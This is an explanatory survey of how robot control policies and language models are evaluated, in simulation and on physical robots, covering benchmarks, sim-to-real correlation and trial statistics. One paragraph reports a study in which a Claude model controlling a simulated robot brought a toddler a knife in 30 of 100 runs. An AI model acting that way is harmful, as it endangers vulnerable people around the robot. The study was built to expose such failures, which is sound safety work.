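General language models are slow, which raises a different problem for simulated tests. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) tested twelve of these models on simulated robots, using four methods of control. In direct control, the model chose every low-level action, such as the force at each joint. In programmatic control, it wrote a Python program that turned sensor readings into actions. In policy control, it gave higher-level commands, such as a walking speed and direction, to an existing policy. In reinforcement learning supervision, it designed the reward and the network, trained a new policy and then used it.

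The overall score was a normalised average across most of the tasks. Claude Mythos Preview scored highest, at 0.389, and Claude Opus 4 lowest, at 0.115. The method of control mattered as much as the model. When the models moved a simulated arm directly on the 40 LIBERO tasks, the best succeeded in 11 of 200 trials (5.5%) and the worst in none. The models did far better when a VLA called MolmoAct proposed each movement and they could accept, change or replace it. But every model did worse than MolmoAct alone, partly because the models overruled movements that would have worked. The models did help on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, and the strongest completed some trials.

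The best score on eleven navigation tasks was 54 out of 100 when models could use a ready-made walking policy for a four-legged robot. Controlling the legs without such a policy was much harder. Several models wrote programs that balanced the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds, but no model ever got the humanoid up from the floor.

A legged robot has to respond to a fall as it begins. Berman and colleagues estimate that real-time control would need about 83 commands a second, while the language models could supply 0.2 to 0.4, which makes them 200 to 400 times too slow. Suppose the robot's body is 30 cm above the floor and its legs go limp. It hits the floor after

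t = √(2h/g) = √(2 × 0.3 / 9.81) ≈ 0.25 s.

A fast enough controller would send about 20 commands in that time, while the language model would still be computing its first. To keep this delay from dominating the results, the team paused the simulator while the model computed, leaving the robot frozen, even in mid-fall, until the next command arrived. The team describes the scores as an approximate upper bound on direct control, meaning the best these models could do if they computed fast enough.

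Such a bound is most informative when the model fails. The humanoid stayed on the floor even though the models had unlimited time to compute each command, so faster chips alone would not have solved the problem. A success with the clock paused shows that the model can work out suitable commands from its sensor readings, but not that it could control a physical robot, which can keep falling while the model computes.

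The bound also covers only speed. Real legs may be easier or harder to control than simulated ones, and better tools can raise a model's score. When the team gave Mythos Preview a cursor that identified objects in the camera image and measured their distance, its success rate on ten LIBERO tasks rose from 6% to 32%. The team also reset the robot after each failed attempt at balancing, and few models balanced it well on the first try. A physical humanoid that falls several times may need repairs before the model learns to balance it.

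The pause matters much less for an arm bolted to a table, which can wait for its next command. The team did not pause the simulation in those tests, so the 5.5% on LIBERO does not depend on it. The pause also matters less when the model writes a program, which then runs at full speed, or when it sends commands to a walking policy, which keeps the robot upright between them. The few runs on a physical robot dog used such high-level commands, so they do not test the paused results for direct control of the joints.

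### Ten tasks for a simulated humanoid

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, tests newer models. It was published on 25 November, a month after a similar project with physical arms. Each model in the benchmark, AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, controls a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Three of the ten tasks involve working something out first: playing a given melody on a toy piano, giving checkmate in one move and adding a number on an abacus. The others are carrying a box to a shelf, loading a dishwasher, loading a washing machine, fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, pouring water through a coffee dripper, watering plants, and walking to a goal without moving a package.

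For each task, the model first gets five practice episodes in different scenes. It can keep only the files it writes, such as notes and code. The company then scores it on ten new scenes that differ in room, lighting, layout and task details. This makes it much harder to memorise a movement than in LIBERO. But the practice and the test use the same simulator, so the notes can include tricks that work only there.

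GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 53.7. These scores include partial credit. Counting only full successes, Astra completed 61 of its 100 episodes, Fable 43 and Sol 41. Astra's lead is too large to be due to chance, while Fable and Sol are nearly tied.

Results varied hugely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In every episode, every model walked to the goal without moving the package, and Astra got perfect scores on the piano, the abacus and the conveyor. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 dishwasher episodes across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the rack. For someone who wants a robot to clear the kitchen table, the dishwasher result is more useful than Astra's average of 71.0. The laundry result is harder to interpret, because simulated clothes may be easier or harder to handle than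 real ones.

### What simulation does well

For some questions, a simulator is a better tool than a physical robot. Exact repetition, for instance, makes comparisons between two policies more precise. If A and B are the results of the two policies on the same starting arrangement, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

Arrangements that are difficult for one policy are often difficult for the other, so the covariance is usually positive and the difference varies less. If both policies succeed 80% of the time and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the comparison needs half as many trials as it would if the policies were tested on unrelated arrangements. Two trials from the same arrangement may still have different results, since both the policy and the physics engine can involve some randomness.

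In a simulator, testers can also change one condition and keep the rest fixed. Chen and colleagues matched each disturbed trial in LIBERO-MOR with an undisturbed one with the same task and random seed. π0.5 kept about 77% of its normal success rate when brightness or shadow changed, but only 34% with motion blur or an out-of-focus lens, so a developer would know to work on blur first. In a laboratory, the daylight may change and the gripper may wear during a few hundred trials, so testers have a harder time being sure what caused a drop in success.

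Simulators can also help developers locate faults. RoboLab automatically records when the gripper takes the wrong object, drops something or hits an obstacle. In LIBERO-MOR, delayed commands hurt all seven policies more than dropped commands did, which is a reason for developers to measure the delay in their hardware early. Some simulated failures are more trustworthy than simulated successes. For example, if a policy picks up soup when the instruction asks for salad dressing, simulating friction more accurately will not fix the error.

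Finally, simulation allows tests that would be indefensible with real people. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written version. In simulation, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures and warn that the rates do not carry over to the real world. Even so, the result is enough for a developer to conclude that this model should not control a robot near children until the problem is fixed.

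## Studies that test the same policies in simulation and on robots

In a paired evaluation, a team tests the same policies on matching tasks in simulation and on a robot. Several teams have done this since 2024, some with hundreds of physical trials. Despite the problems with friction and memorised benchmarks, the best simulators usually put policies in roughly the right order. They are much worse at predicting how often a policy will succeed.

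### How to measure agreement

Suppose a team tests three policies both ways and gets these scores:

| Policy | Physical robot | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and says how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. If Rᵢ is the physical score of policy i, Sᵢ its simulated score, and R̄ and S̄ the averages, then

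r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²].

Here the averages are 0.567 and 0.417. Policy A is above average in both columns, and B and C are below average in both, so every product in the numerator is positive. The products add up to 0.0617. The denominator is √(0.0867 × 0.0517) = 0.0669, which gives r = 0.92.

Despite this high correlation, the simulator scored every policy too low and wrongly ranked C above B. Pearson correlation doesn't measure whether scores are too low overall, so halving every simulated score or subtracting 0.1 from each would leave r unchanged. The ranking error lowers r only slightly because A is so far ahead of the others.

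Researchers therefore often add the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which measures how badly a simulator misorders policies. For each policy, one finds the others that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, takes the largest difference in physical score among them, and then averages over all N policies:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × 1[(Sᵢ < Sⱼ) ≠ (Rᵢ < Rⱼ)].

The last term is 1 if policies i and j are in a different order in simulation than in the physical trials, and 0 otherwise. Policy A is ranked correctly, so it contributes 0. B and C are swapped in the simulation ranking, and their physical scores differ by 0.1, so each contributes 0.1. The result is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.067. A perfect ranking would give 0, and a complete reversal of these three policies would give 0.37.

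MMRV doesn't detect scores that are all too low either. To measure that error, one can average the gaps between the two columns, which here gives (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

### SIMPLER and the fixed camera

SIMPLER, a set of simulated test scenes released in 2024, established the comparison of simulated and physical results for policies that handle objects. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,500 paired trials with two types of robot and eight families of tasks. They found a strong correlation between simulated and physical performance. The main obstacles were differences between simulation and reality in how the arm responded to commands and how the images looked. The team reduced both without building an exact copy of each real scene. SIMPLER also reproduced some weaknesses of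 individual policies, such as sensitivity to particular changes in the scene.

To make the images look real, SIMPLER pasted the background from a real photograph behind the simulated robot. This works as long as the camera stays still. But most generalist policies now also use a camera on the robot's wrist, and a flat photograph cannot show how the background changes as the wrist moves. So although SIMPLER worked well for the policies of its day, it could not test many later ones with the cameras they normally use.

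### PolaRiS: rebuilding a scene from video

*POLARIS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the flat photograph with a three-dimensional reconstruction. To set up a scene in the system, PolaRiS, a user films it for two to five minutes, with a printed pattern of known size in view to set the scale. Software then uses a method called Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as a very large number of small flat disks, each with its own position, orientation, size, colour and opacity, and adjusts them until pictures drawn from the disks match the video. Because the disks have positions in space, the computer can draw the scene from any viewpoint, including that of a camera on the robot's moving wrist.

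The disks only provide the picture, so PolaRiS also derives a solid surface from them, which a standard physics simulator uses to compute contact. PolaRiS reconstructs the robot the same way from a separate video and ties each disk to one segment of the arm so that the two move together. For loose objects such as cups, a neural network generates a 3D model from a few photographs and fills in the sides the camera did not see. Friction and most other contact settings are the simulator's defaults, and an object's mass comes from a standard density unless the user enters one. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in total.

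These scenes look convincing to people, but at first, tests in them did not rank policies reliably. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes two experiments that combined real and simulated components to find the cause. In one, the policy π0-FAST received real camera images while the simulator determined where the arm went after each command, and performance did not drop. In the other, the real arm carried out the commands but the policy received simulated images, and performance fell by about 25% across three tasks.

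Jain and colleagues conclude that the images were the main problem, but the experiments only partly support this. In the first experiment, the simulator controlled the arm's movement, but the robot touched real objects. In the second, the team judged success in the simulator, where the objects were simulated too. Errors in simulated contact may therefore explain some of the 25%.

The team improved the correlation between simulated and real results by getting the policies used to the simulator's images. They teleoperated the simulated robot through about 350 demonstrations in 15 other reconstructed scenes, then trained each policy for 1,000 more steps on a mixture of 10% simulated and 90% real data, which took under 25 minutes. None of these scenes or objects appeared in the later test, so the policies did not practise the test tasks. Adding demonstrations from the test scenes made little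 difference to the correlation. After this training, even scenes with cruder graphics gave fairly good correlations, though Gaussian splatting gave the best. Training for much longer made the correlation worse because the policies began to overfit to the simulated data.

### What 600 physical trials showed

For the paired test, Jain and colleagues used five policies: π0.5, π0-FAST, π0, an early version of π0, and a simpler policy built on the PaliGemma image-and-text model. All five controlled the same type of robot arm in six scenes. The tasks included putting food in a bowl, stacking blocks on a tray and moving a cup onto a cutting board. Each policy had 20 physical trials and 50 simulated ones per scene, for a total of 600 physical trials. People scored the physical trials for progress, and a program scored the simulated ones by the same rules.

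The policies ran on the robot in their original form, without the extra training, so the test compared each original policy with a slightly altered copy. Jain and colleagues consider this legitimate as long as the same fixed procedure produces every copy.

The correlation averaged 0.83, compared with 0.9 in the earlier version of the study. PolaRiS scores also correlated at 0.98 with scores on RoboArena, the benchmark on physical robots, but only four of the policies had RoboArena results.

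The team also used the physical trials to check LIBERO. They trained each policy on 90 LIBERO tasks for 50,000 steps and ran 4,500 simulated trials per policy, which took roughly ten times as much computing as the PolaRiS tests. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO, but on physical robots they ranged from poor to good. This mismatch may arise because LIBERO's scenes look so unlike real ones, or because long training on the test tasks lifts even weak policies close to the maximum score. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, but either one is a reason not to choose a robot policy by its LIBERO score.

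Developers sometimes measure how closely a policy's predicted movements match those in recorded demonstrations, which needs neither a robot nor a simulator. This measure also correlated poorly with physical performance.

PolaRiS mostly uses default physics settings, so it tested whether its rankings would hold if those settings changed. It varied the objects' friction and mass by up to 20% in either direction and the settings of the arm's controller by up to 10%. Every policy did worse, but r stayed at 0.76 or above. In the earlier example, a 20% error in friction made the sliding object miss its mark every time. In the PolaRiS tasks, however, the robot mostly grips an object, lifts it and sets it down, and altered physics probably makes this harder for all the policies in a similar way. These results support using simulation to compare policies on such tasks, but not to estimate their success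 rates, because the scores fell when the settings changed.

Jain and colleagues say that PolaRiS still has a lot of room for improvement in matching absolute performance. The PaliGemma policy lost more of its performance in simulation than the others, perhaps because it started from a model that had not been trained on robot data. The team does not yet know why some policies cope better with simulated images. The six tasks also leave out soft objects and complicated contact, which RoboArena includes. In one of the six, the instruction is to scrub a frying pan with a sponge, but a robot gets full marks for moving the sponge into the pan. The team recommends PolaRiS for quick, cheap estimates during development and says that it does not entirely replace physical tests.

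### SimFoundry and the dispute over extra training

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher correlation without any extra training. SimFoundry also rebuilds a scene from video, but it automates more of the work. It finds each object, generates a 3D model of it, works out its position in the scene and uses a general image-and-text model to estimate its mass and friction. It can also handle objects with moving parts, such as drawers. The process can run without human help, but when preparing these paired tests, the team mainly used a tool in SimFoundry that let them correct object positions by hand.

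The team used seven tasks. On four simpler ones, such as putting a marker in a cup, it tested five generalist policies without further training: π0, π0.5, two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T, and DreamZero, a different type of policy called a world-action model. On three harder ones, such as opening a drawer, putting a marker inside and closing it, it tested three policies after training each on 50 physical demonstrations of the task. Each policy had 25 trials per task, and only complete success counted. Over the seven tasks, r averaged 0.911 and MMRV averaged 0.018.

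Ranawaka and colleagues then rebuilt their scenes in PolaRiS and tested the same policies there. Over six tasks, r averaged only about 0.31. It could not be computed for the seventh because every policy failed every simulated trial. On the task of putting a cup in a bowl, r was −0.40. GR00T N1.6 had the lowest success rate on the robot (68%) but the highest in PolaRiS (76%). π0.5 succeeded in every physical trial and in 36% of the simulated ones.

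PolaRiS did much worse in this comparison, but Ranawaka and colleagues tested it without the extra training it relies on. Jain and colleagues, who built PolaRiS, had already found that it ranks policies poorly without that training, so the two teams agree on that point. Ranawaka and colleagues also tried a copy of π0.5 with the PolaRiS training, and its success rates rose, but they excluded it from the comparison because they wanted to test policies unchanged. They built the PolaRiS scenes themselves and had to modify them, for example by adding an invisible flat surface so that a marker would not roll away. Neither study tests SimFoundry against PolaRiS with its full procedure on the same tasks, so it remains unclear which ranks policies better when each is used as intended.

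The teams mainly disagree about whether a tester may change a policy before testing it. A policy trained on photographs may fail in a simulator merely because shadows are missing, which has no bearing on how it would perform in a kitchen. A few minutes of training remove some of this handicap. However, the copy in the simulator is then no longer the policy that will control the robot, and the training may hide a weakness or remove it only from the copy. Training also requires access to the network's parameters, which a customer or an outside tester often doesn't have. The PolaRiS procedure takes little extra work for a company that compares its own policies, but an outside tester with a finished product may have to test it as it is.

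### How much training is too much

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (June 2026) measured the effect of such training in a different simulator. The team ran five policies on nine tabletop tasks, with 1,115 physical trials and 11,800 simulated ones. They varied the camera images, the positions of the objects, the wording of the instruction, or the object the robot had to handle. The study used three simulators: SIMPLER, VLA-Arena and REALM, which combines realistic images with an arm adjusted to move like the real one.

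| Simulator | Average r | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.030 |

SIMPLER, which had correlated strongly with physical results for older policies, came last. The averages also hide large differences within a single simulator. VLA-Arena had an r of 0.987 when the instructions changed but only 0.241 when the images did. Each policy had just five physical trials per task under each condition, or about 45 across all nine tasks, which leaves a margin of error of up to 15 percentage points. Some of the apparent ranking errors may therefore be due to chance.

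The study also tested whether policies have the same weaknesses in simulation as on a robot. On the physical robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by new positions, new wording and altered images. REALM produced the same ranking. In VLA-Arena, new positions hurt performance far more than unfamiliar objects did, so a developer who relied on it would probably work on the wrong problem first. SIMPLER's tests did not include unfamiliar objects.

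Training each policy on ten simulated demonstrations per task raised REALM's average r from 0.785 to 0.878. With 20 demonstrations, the ranking was still reasonable, but the pattern of weaknesses matched the physical robot less well than with no extra training. This is probably because the policies had started to memorise the simulated tasks and no longer responded properly to changes such as a reworded instruction. These results give some support to both sides of the dispute. A little training improved the agreement, as in PolaRiS, but too much hid real weaknesses, which is the risk of altering a policy before a test. REALM trained policies on the test tasks themselves, whereas PolaRiS used other tasks and scenes, so the safe amount of training may differ between simulators.

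X Square Robot tried to reduce the need for such training by matching its simulator more closely to its hardware. Its *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes simulated arms that follow the same commands as the real ones to within millimetres. The company aims for a model's simulated and physical scores to agree, and it reports a correlation of 0.84 between them for a model trained only on real data. Such a correlation can help a developer predict which tasks will be difficult for a policy, but it doesn't show that the better of two policies would also score higher in simulation.

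### Video world models

PolaRiS and SimFoundry still need someone to film a scene and define its physics. A video world model, which is a neural network that predicts the next camera images from the robot's actions, can be used instead of a physics simulator and requires neither step.

A trial starts with a real photograph, for example of a cup beside a dish rack. The policy receives the photograph and an instruction and computes a movement. The video model receives the recent images and that movement, and generates the images the cameras would see next. The policy uses the new images to compute another movement, and the cycle repeats until the time is up. A person or another AI model then watches the video and scores it.

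A video-generating model has learned what usually happens in robot videos, but it has no physics equations to prevent a cup in its video from vanishing or passing through the table. Each image it generates also becomes part of the input for the next, so a small mistake can grow over a long trial.

Jain and colleagues tested Ctrl-World, an open video model, on the policies from their PolaRiS study, with people judging the videos. The model often generated impossible events when the robot touched objects. The judges had trouble scoring the videos, and the model clearly misordered some policies (MMRV 0.23). In 2025, Google DeepMind tested its own Gemini Robotics policies in a simulator based on its video model Veo. Jain and colleagues call results from this kind of work promising but note that the scenes were less varied than theirs.

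Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, got a much better result. They took an existing general video model with 1.3 billion parameters and trained it on DROID, the large collection of robot demonstrations. To stop errors from building up, they trained it partly on its own imperfect images, so that it learned to recover from them. Other methods that relied on generated images produced plausible videos that followed the robot's commands less faithfully, so the team mixed in steps based on real images, which kept commands connected to their effects. The finished model generates about 15 images a second, compared with fewer than six for Ctrl-World at the same number of processing steps.

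Starting from RoboArena images, the team ran eight policies in the video model for up to 30 seconds at a time and produced 4,186 videos. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored each video from 0 to 5. The policies' average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard. The work took the equivalent of 100 hours on one high-end graphics chip, so it was far cheaper than repeating the trials on robots.

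Some of this success comes from the scoring scale. A robot gets 5 points for finishing the task and 2 for approaching the right object. If the video goes wrong just as the robot touches the object, it gets 3, or 4 if the robot is already handling it. Partial credit makes sense for ranking, because a policy should not lose all its points when the model makes a cup disappear. But the score is not a success rate, since nobody knows how the trials with faulty video would have ended. When only full successes counted, r was 0.901. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, r was 0.944 on the full scale and 0.876 for full successes only.

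The choice of camera also affected the correlation. GPT-4o used the fixed cameras to judge success and the wrist camera only to spot errors in the video. When it also used the wrist camera to judge success, the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the policies, fell from 0.970 to 0.862. All these correlations are fairly high, but the best one depends on a particular way of scoring. It would be more reliable if the same method also predicted the results of policies that were not yet on the leaderboard.

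RoboWorld's result does not necessarily contradict the poor one for Ctrl-World. With more than 500 videos per policy from many different scenes, random errors in the video can largely cancel out, and Jeon and colleagues found that the correlation improved as they added trials. PolaRiS covered only six scenes. The two models also differ, and no one has run both through the same paired test. A video model's scores may well show which policy is better on average but not which is better in a particular kitchen.

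The team also edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft, an operating theatre and a mine, and reports a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary RoboArena leaderboard. It suggests that this method could allow safe tests before robots work in such places. However, the correlation shows only that a new background barely changed the ranking inside the video model. No robot carried out a trial in a mine, so the result doesn't show how dust on the camera or an uneven floor would affect performance. Jeon and colleagues name long periods of contact, during which the model has to keep objects consistent, as a main limitation.

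### Why a high correlation can mislead

Most of these correlations come from very few policies. If simulated and physical scores were unrelated, a test with three policies would produce an r above 0.9 about one time in seven, assuming normally distributed scores. With five policies, it would happen about one time in fifty. Three of SimFoundry's seven correlations come from three policies each. For a single correlation of 0.83 from five policies, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.99. The interval for RoboWorld's eight policies is much narrower, from about 0.94 to 0.998. PolaRiS provides stronger evidence than a single five-policy correlation because the correlation was high in each of its six scenes, but the same five policies appeared in all of them and four belong to the π family. Its confidence intervals account for chance variation in the trials,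 but not for the possibility that other policies would behave differently.

The mix of policies matters as much as their number. Suppose a simulator's score equals the physical score plus a random error. If σ_R is the spread (standard deviation) of the policies' physical scores and σ_E that of the errors, then

r ≈ σ_R / √(σ_R² + σ_E²).

If a simulator's typical error is 10 percentage points, r is 0.95 when the policies have a spread of 30 points but only 0.45 when the spread is 5 points, even though the simulator is equally accurate in both cases. Published studies tend to include both weak and strong policies, which makes a high r easier to get. Developers usually have a harder question, such as whether this week's version is better than last week's, and a correlation from a varied group of policies does little to answer it. MMRV doesn't solve this problem, because it increases by almost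 nothing when the simulator ranks two nearly equal policies in the wrong order.

Nearly all the paired tests in these studies also used rigid objects on a table, so their correlations don't show how well simulation predicts a robot's performance with laundry or a bag of rice.

The most serious limit concerns absolute success. Ranawaka and colleagues published the success rates behind their correlations, which makes it possible to work out the average gap between simulation and reality for each task:

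| Task | Policies | r | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishware | 3 | 0.883 | 47 |
| Store marker in drawer | 3 | 0.915 | 39 |
| Throw away trash | 3 | 0.910 | 21 |
| Cup in bowl | 5 | 0.907 | 15 |
| Clear table | 5 | 0.810 | 10 |
| Serve fruits | 5 | 0.960 | 8 |
| Marker in cup | 5 | 0.995 | 2 |

The average r was almost the same for the three harder tasks at the top (0.90) as for the other four (0.92), but the average gap was about four times as large, at 36 points compared with 9. For the marker in the drawer, the three policies had success rates of 0%, 4% and 20% in simulation and 32%, 48% and 60% on the robot. The simulator ranked the policies correctly, but a developer relying on the simulated rates might have abandoned all three.

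The team reduced the gap on these harder tasks by starting simulated trials partway through, for example with the drawer already open. The average correlation rose from 0.90 to 0.95, and the simulated success rates for the marker task rose to 36%, 52% and 76%. This method helps identify which stage causes trouble. But the team compared these shortened simulated tasks with complete tasks on the robot, so the match was closer partly because an easier test made up for a simulator that was too hard. The two effects may not cancel out on another task.

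These gaps also vary too much for a single correction to fix. In SimFoundry, π0 stacked the dishes in 34% of simulated trials and 100% of physical ones, while GR00T N1.7 served the fruit in 32% of simulated trials and 40% of physical ones. A developer with 20 candidate policies and time to try three on a robot can already sensibly use a simulator with a good record in paired tests to choose the three. But a restaurant that needs to know whether a robot will break one cup in a hundred or one in ten needs trials on the robot.

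## Controlled trials on physical robots

Trials on a physical robot include friction, motor delays and the way a sponge squashes without anyone having to model them. But they can still mislead, because the light changes during the day, grippers wear, and the person who resets the scene may want the new policy to do better. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) criticised robotics papers for reporting success rates with little information about the number of trials, the starting arrangements or what counted as success, and proposed rules for better experiments. Most of these researchers work at the Toyota Research Institute, which then applied similar rules on a large scale in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*.

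### Defining success before the first trial

Kress-Gazit and colleagues want a detailed success criterion written down before a trial begins. Three of them once watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hover over the table for a few seconds, then put the cup down and tip it over. Two called this a failure and the third a success. A written criterion would have specified that the robot must put the cup back upright. If success isn't defined until after the trial, a judge can settle every doubtful case in favour of the policy they prefer, without noticing. The person who designed the task should write the criterion and someone else should use it to score the trial, because a second person is more likely to notice vague wording.

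Small differences in the criterion for success can change the result a lot. *Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated benchmarks often show success rates above 95% for grasping an object. When the paper's own simulated test required the robot to grasp a particular part, such as the cap of a bottle, the best policy succeeded in 80% of trials. The two figures come from different tests, so the gap is only a rough guide to the effect of the criterion.

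### Giving every policy the same start

Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies for folding a T-shirt, running each policy five times from each of five starting arrangements. Policy A succeeded in 72% of trials and policy B in 80%. Both policies succeeded every time on three of the arrangements, and both mostly failed on a fourth. If A had by chance been tested mostly on easy arrangements and B mostly on hard ones, A would have looked much better.

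Matching also helps to reveal changes in the laboratory. After the room was reorganised, the team ran policy A again on four of the same arrangements. It had succeeded in 13 of 20 trials on them, but it failed all eight new trials. If its true success rate were still 65%, the chance of eight failures in a row would be about 1 in 4,400. The shirts were in the same positions as before, so something else must have changed. A developer who had tested a new policy in the reorganised room and compared it with A's old score would have blamed the new policy. Both policies therefore need to run in the same session.

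Repeating a few arrangements many times has a drawback, though. Trials from the same arrangement tend to end the same way, so each repeat adds little information about how the policy would do with the shirt in a new position. If there are n trials in all, m on each arrangement, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same arrangement, they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. With ρ = 0.5, fifty trials on five arrangements are worth only nine. The Toyota team avoided this problem by using 50 different arrangements for each physical task and giving all the policies the same 50.

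### Random order and blind operators

Suppose a gripper wears during a day of testing, so that the success rate of any policy falls steadily from 80% to 70% over 100 trials. If policy A runs in the first 50 trials and policy B in the last 50, A will average 77.5% and B 72.5%, even though they are equally good. Changing daylight, warming motors and a tired operator can have the same effect. If the two policies run in random order instead, the wear will still lower both scores, but both will average about 75%.

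In the Toyota study, the operator set up one arrangement and ran every policy on it once, in random order, before moving on to the next. The operator restored the arrangement after each trial. With a fixed order, the same policy would always have gone first, and the operator could have learned which one it was.

The operators did not know which policy was running. This guards against favouring one policy when resetting the scene, scoring a trial or deciding how long to wait for a stuck robot. For example, an operator who knew the new policy was next might place the cup a centimetre closer to where the gripper usually closes. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also advise against letting the people who recorded the demonstrations run the tests, since they know from experience which set-ups suit the robot.

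Blinding a robot experiment is harder than blinding a drug trial, because the operator watches the policy work. One of Toyota's policies tended to start on the wrong task before turning to the right one, and an experienced operator might learn to identify the policy from that behaviour. It would help to have each trial scored from video by someone who has seen none of the others, but this would not correct for an operator who made the task easier for one policy when resetting the scene.

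### Reporting every trial

If a robot succeeds in 15 of 20 trials and the developer then discards three of the five failures because a camera froze or the light was odd, the success rate rises from 75% to 88%. Some trials are invalid, but testers should decide in advance which faults invalidate a trial, apply the same rule to successes, and report how many trials they excluded. Leaving out failures is even easier in publicity, where a company can choose its best video.

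Failures are also worth describing, because a success rate doesn't show how a policy failed. In another of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' comparisons, two policies had to put an energy bar on a tray. The first succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and the second in 14. In its failures, the first policy mostly didn't grasp the bar or dropped it too early. The second grasped the bar every time, but in all six of its failures it took the bar to the wrong place. A developer would fix these two policies in quite different ways.

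The Toyota team was unusually open about its own errors. It reported that 104 simulated trials, about 0.2% of the total, were missing and that it had corrected the results of five physical trials after checking them. It also disclosed that a programming error, discovered only after the physical trials, had wrongly scaled some of the training data. Repeating the physical trials would have cost too much, so the team measured the error's effect in simulation and found little difference in familiar conditions. In April 2026, the institute published the trial-by-trial data behind *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, with a "true" or "false" for each attempt, so anyone can redo the statistics.

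### How many trials a comparison needs

Even a perfectly run experiment is subject to chance. If a robot succeeds in 15 of 20 trials, the standard exact method, called Clopper-Pearson, finds the lowest and highest true success rates that are reasonably compatible with that result. The lower limit is the rate p at which 15 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summed over k = 15 to 20,

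where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 20 trials succeed. This gives p = 51%. The upper limit, where 15 or fewer successes would occur 2.5% of the time, is 91%. So the robot may fail half the time or one time in eleven. With 150 successes in 200 trials, the interval narrows to about 68–81%. Ten times as many trials make it only about three times as narrow, because its width shrinks with the square root of their number.

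*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* reports that most robotics studies run just 20 to 40 physical trials. Toyota's 50 per task, policy and condition is high by comparison, but the resulting uncertainty intervals are still generally 20 to 30 percentage points wide, according to the project page for *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*.

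Comparing two policies takes even more trials, since both results are uncertain. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of trials each policy needs is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 80% and 90%, n is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 trials per policy. With 50 trials each, the test would miss the difference more than two times in three. Telling 80% from 85% takes about 900 trials per policy, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

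Some differences in success rate look convincing but may be due to chance. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had two policies flip a pancake and serve it on a plate. The first succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and the second in 11 of 17 (65%). Assuming that all success rates were equally likely before the test, the team calculated an 11% chance that the second policy is better. With ten times as many trials and the same success rates, there would be almost no doubt that the first is better. Readers cannot tell these two cases apart if a paper gives only the percentages.

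The Toyota team concludes that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. The warning seems fair, given how small most experiments are. It applies less when one policy succeeds 90% of the time and the other 30%, because 20 trials of each are plenty to detect a gap that large.

### Stopping early without more false positives

Running 20 trials, checking the result and adding 20 more if it is unclear makes a false positive more likely, because each check is another opportunity for random variation to look like a real difference. Testers are tempted to do this because they rarely know the size of the difference beforehand. If two policies are equally good and a tester applies an ordinary 5% test after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 trials, stopping at the first significant result, the chance of declaring a false winner is about 14%.

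Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a method called STEP that lets testers look after every trial. The tester first fixes N, the largest number of trials they are willing to run per policy, and α, the acceptable chance of declaring the new policy better when it is not. STEP spreads α evenly over the experiment as a risk budget:

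f(n) = α / N, so that Σ f(n) = α.

With α = 5% and N = 100, the budget grows by 0.05 percentage points with each trial. Before the experiment, a program works out which scores are extreme enough to justify stopping. If both policies succeed half the time, the new one would lead 3–0 after three trials each about 1.6% of the time. This exceeds the budget of 0.15% at that point, so the tester has to continue. A 5–0 lead after five trials each would occur about 0.1% of the time, which is within the budget of 0.25%, so the tester can stop. The program repeats this calculation for every possible score and a range of success rates, and also in the other direction in case the old policy is better. If neither policy wins within N trials, the result is undecided.

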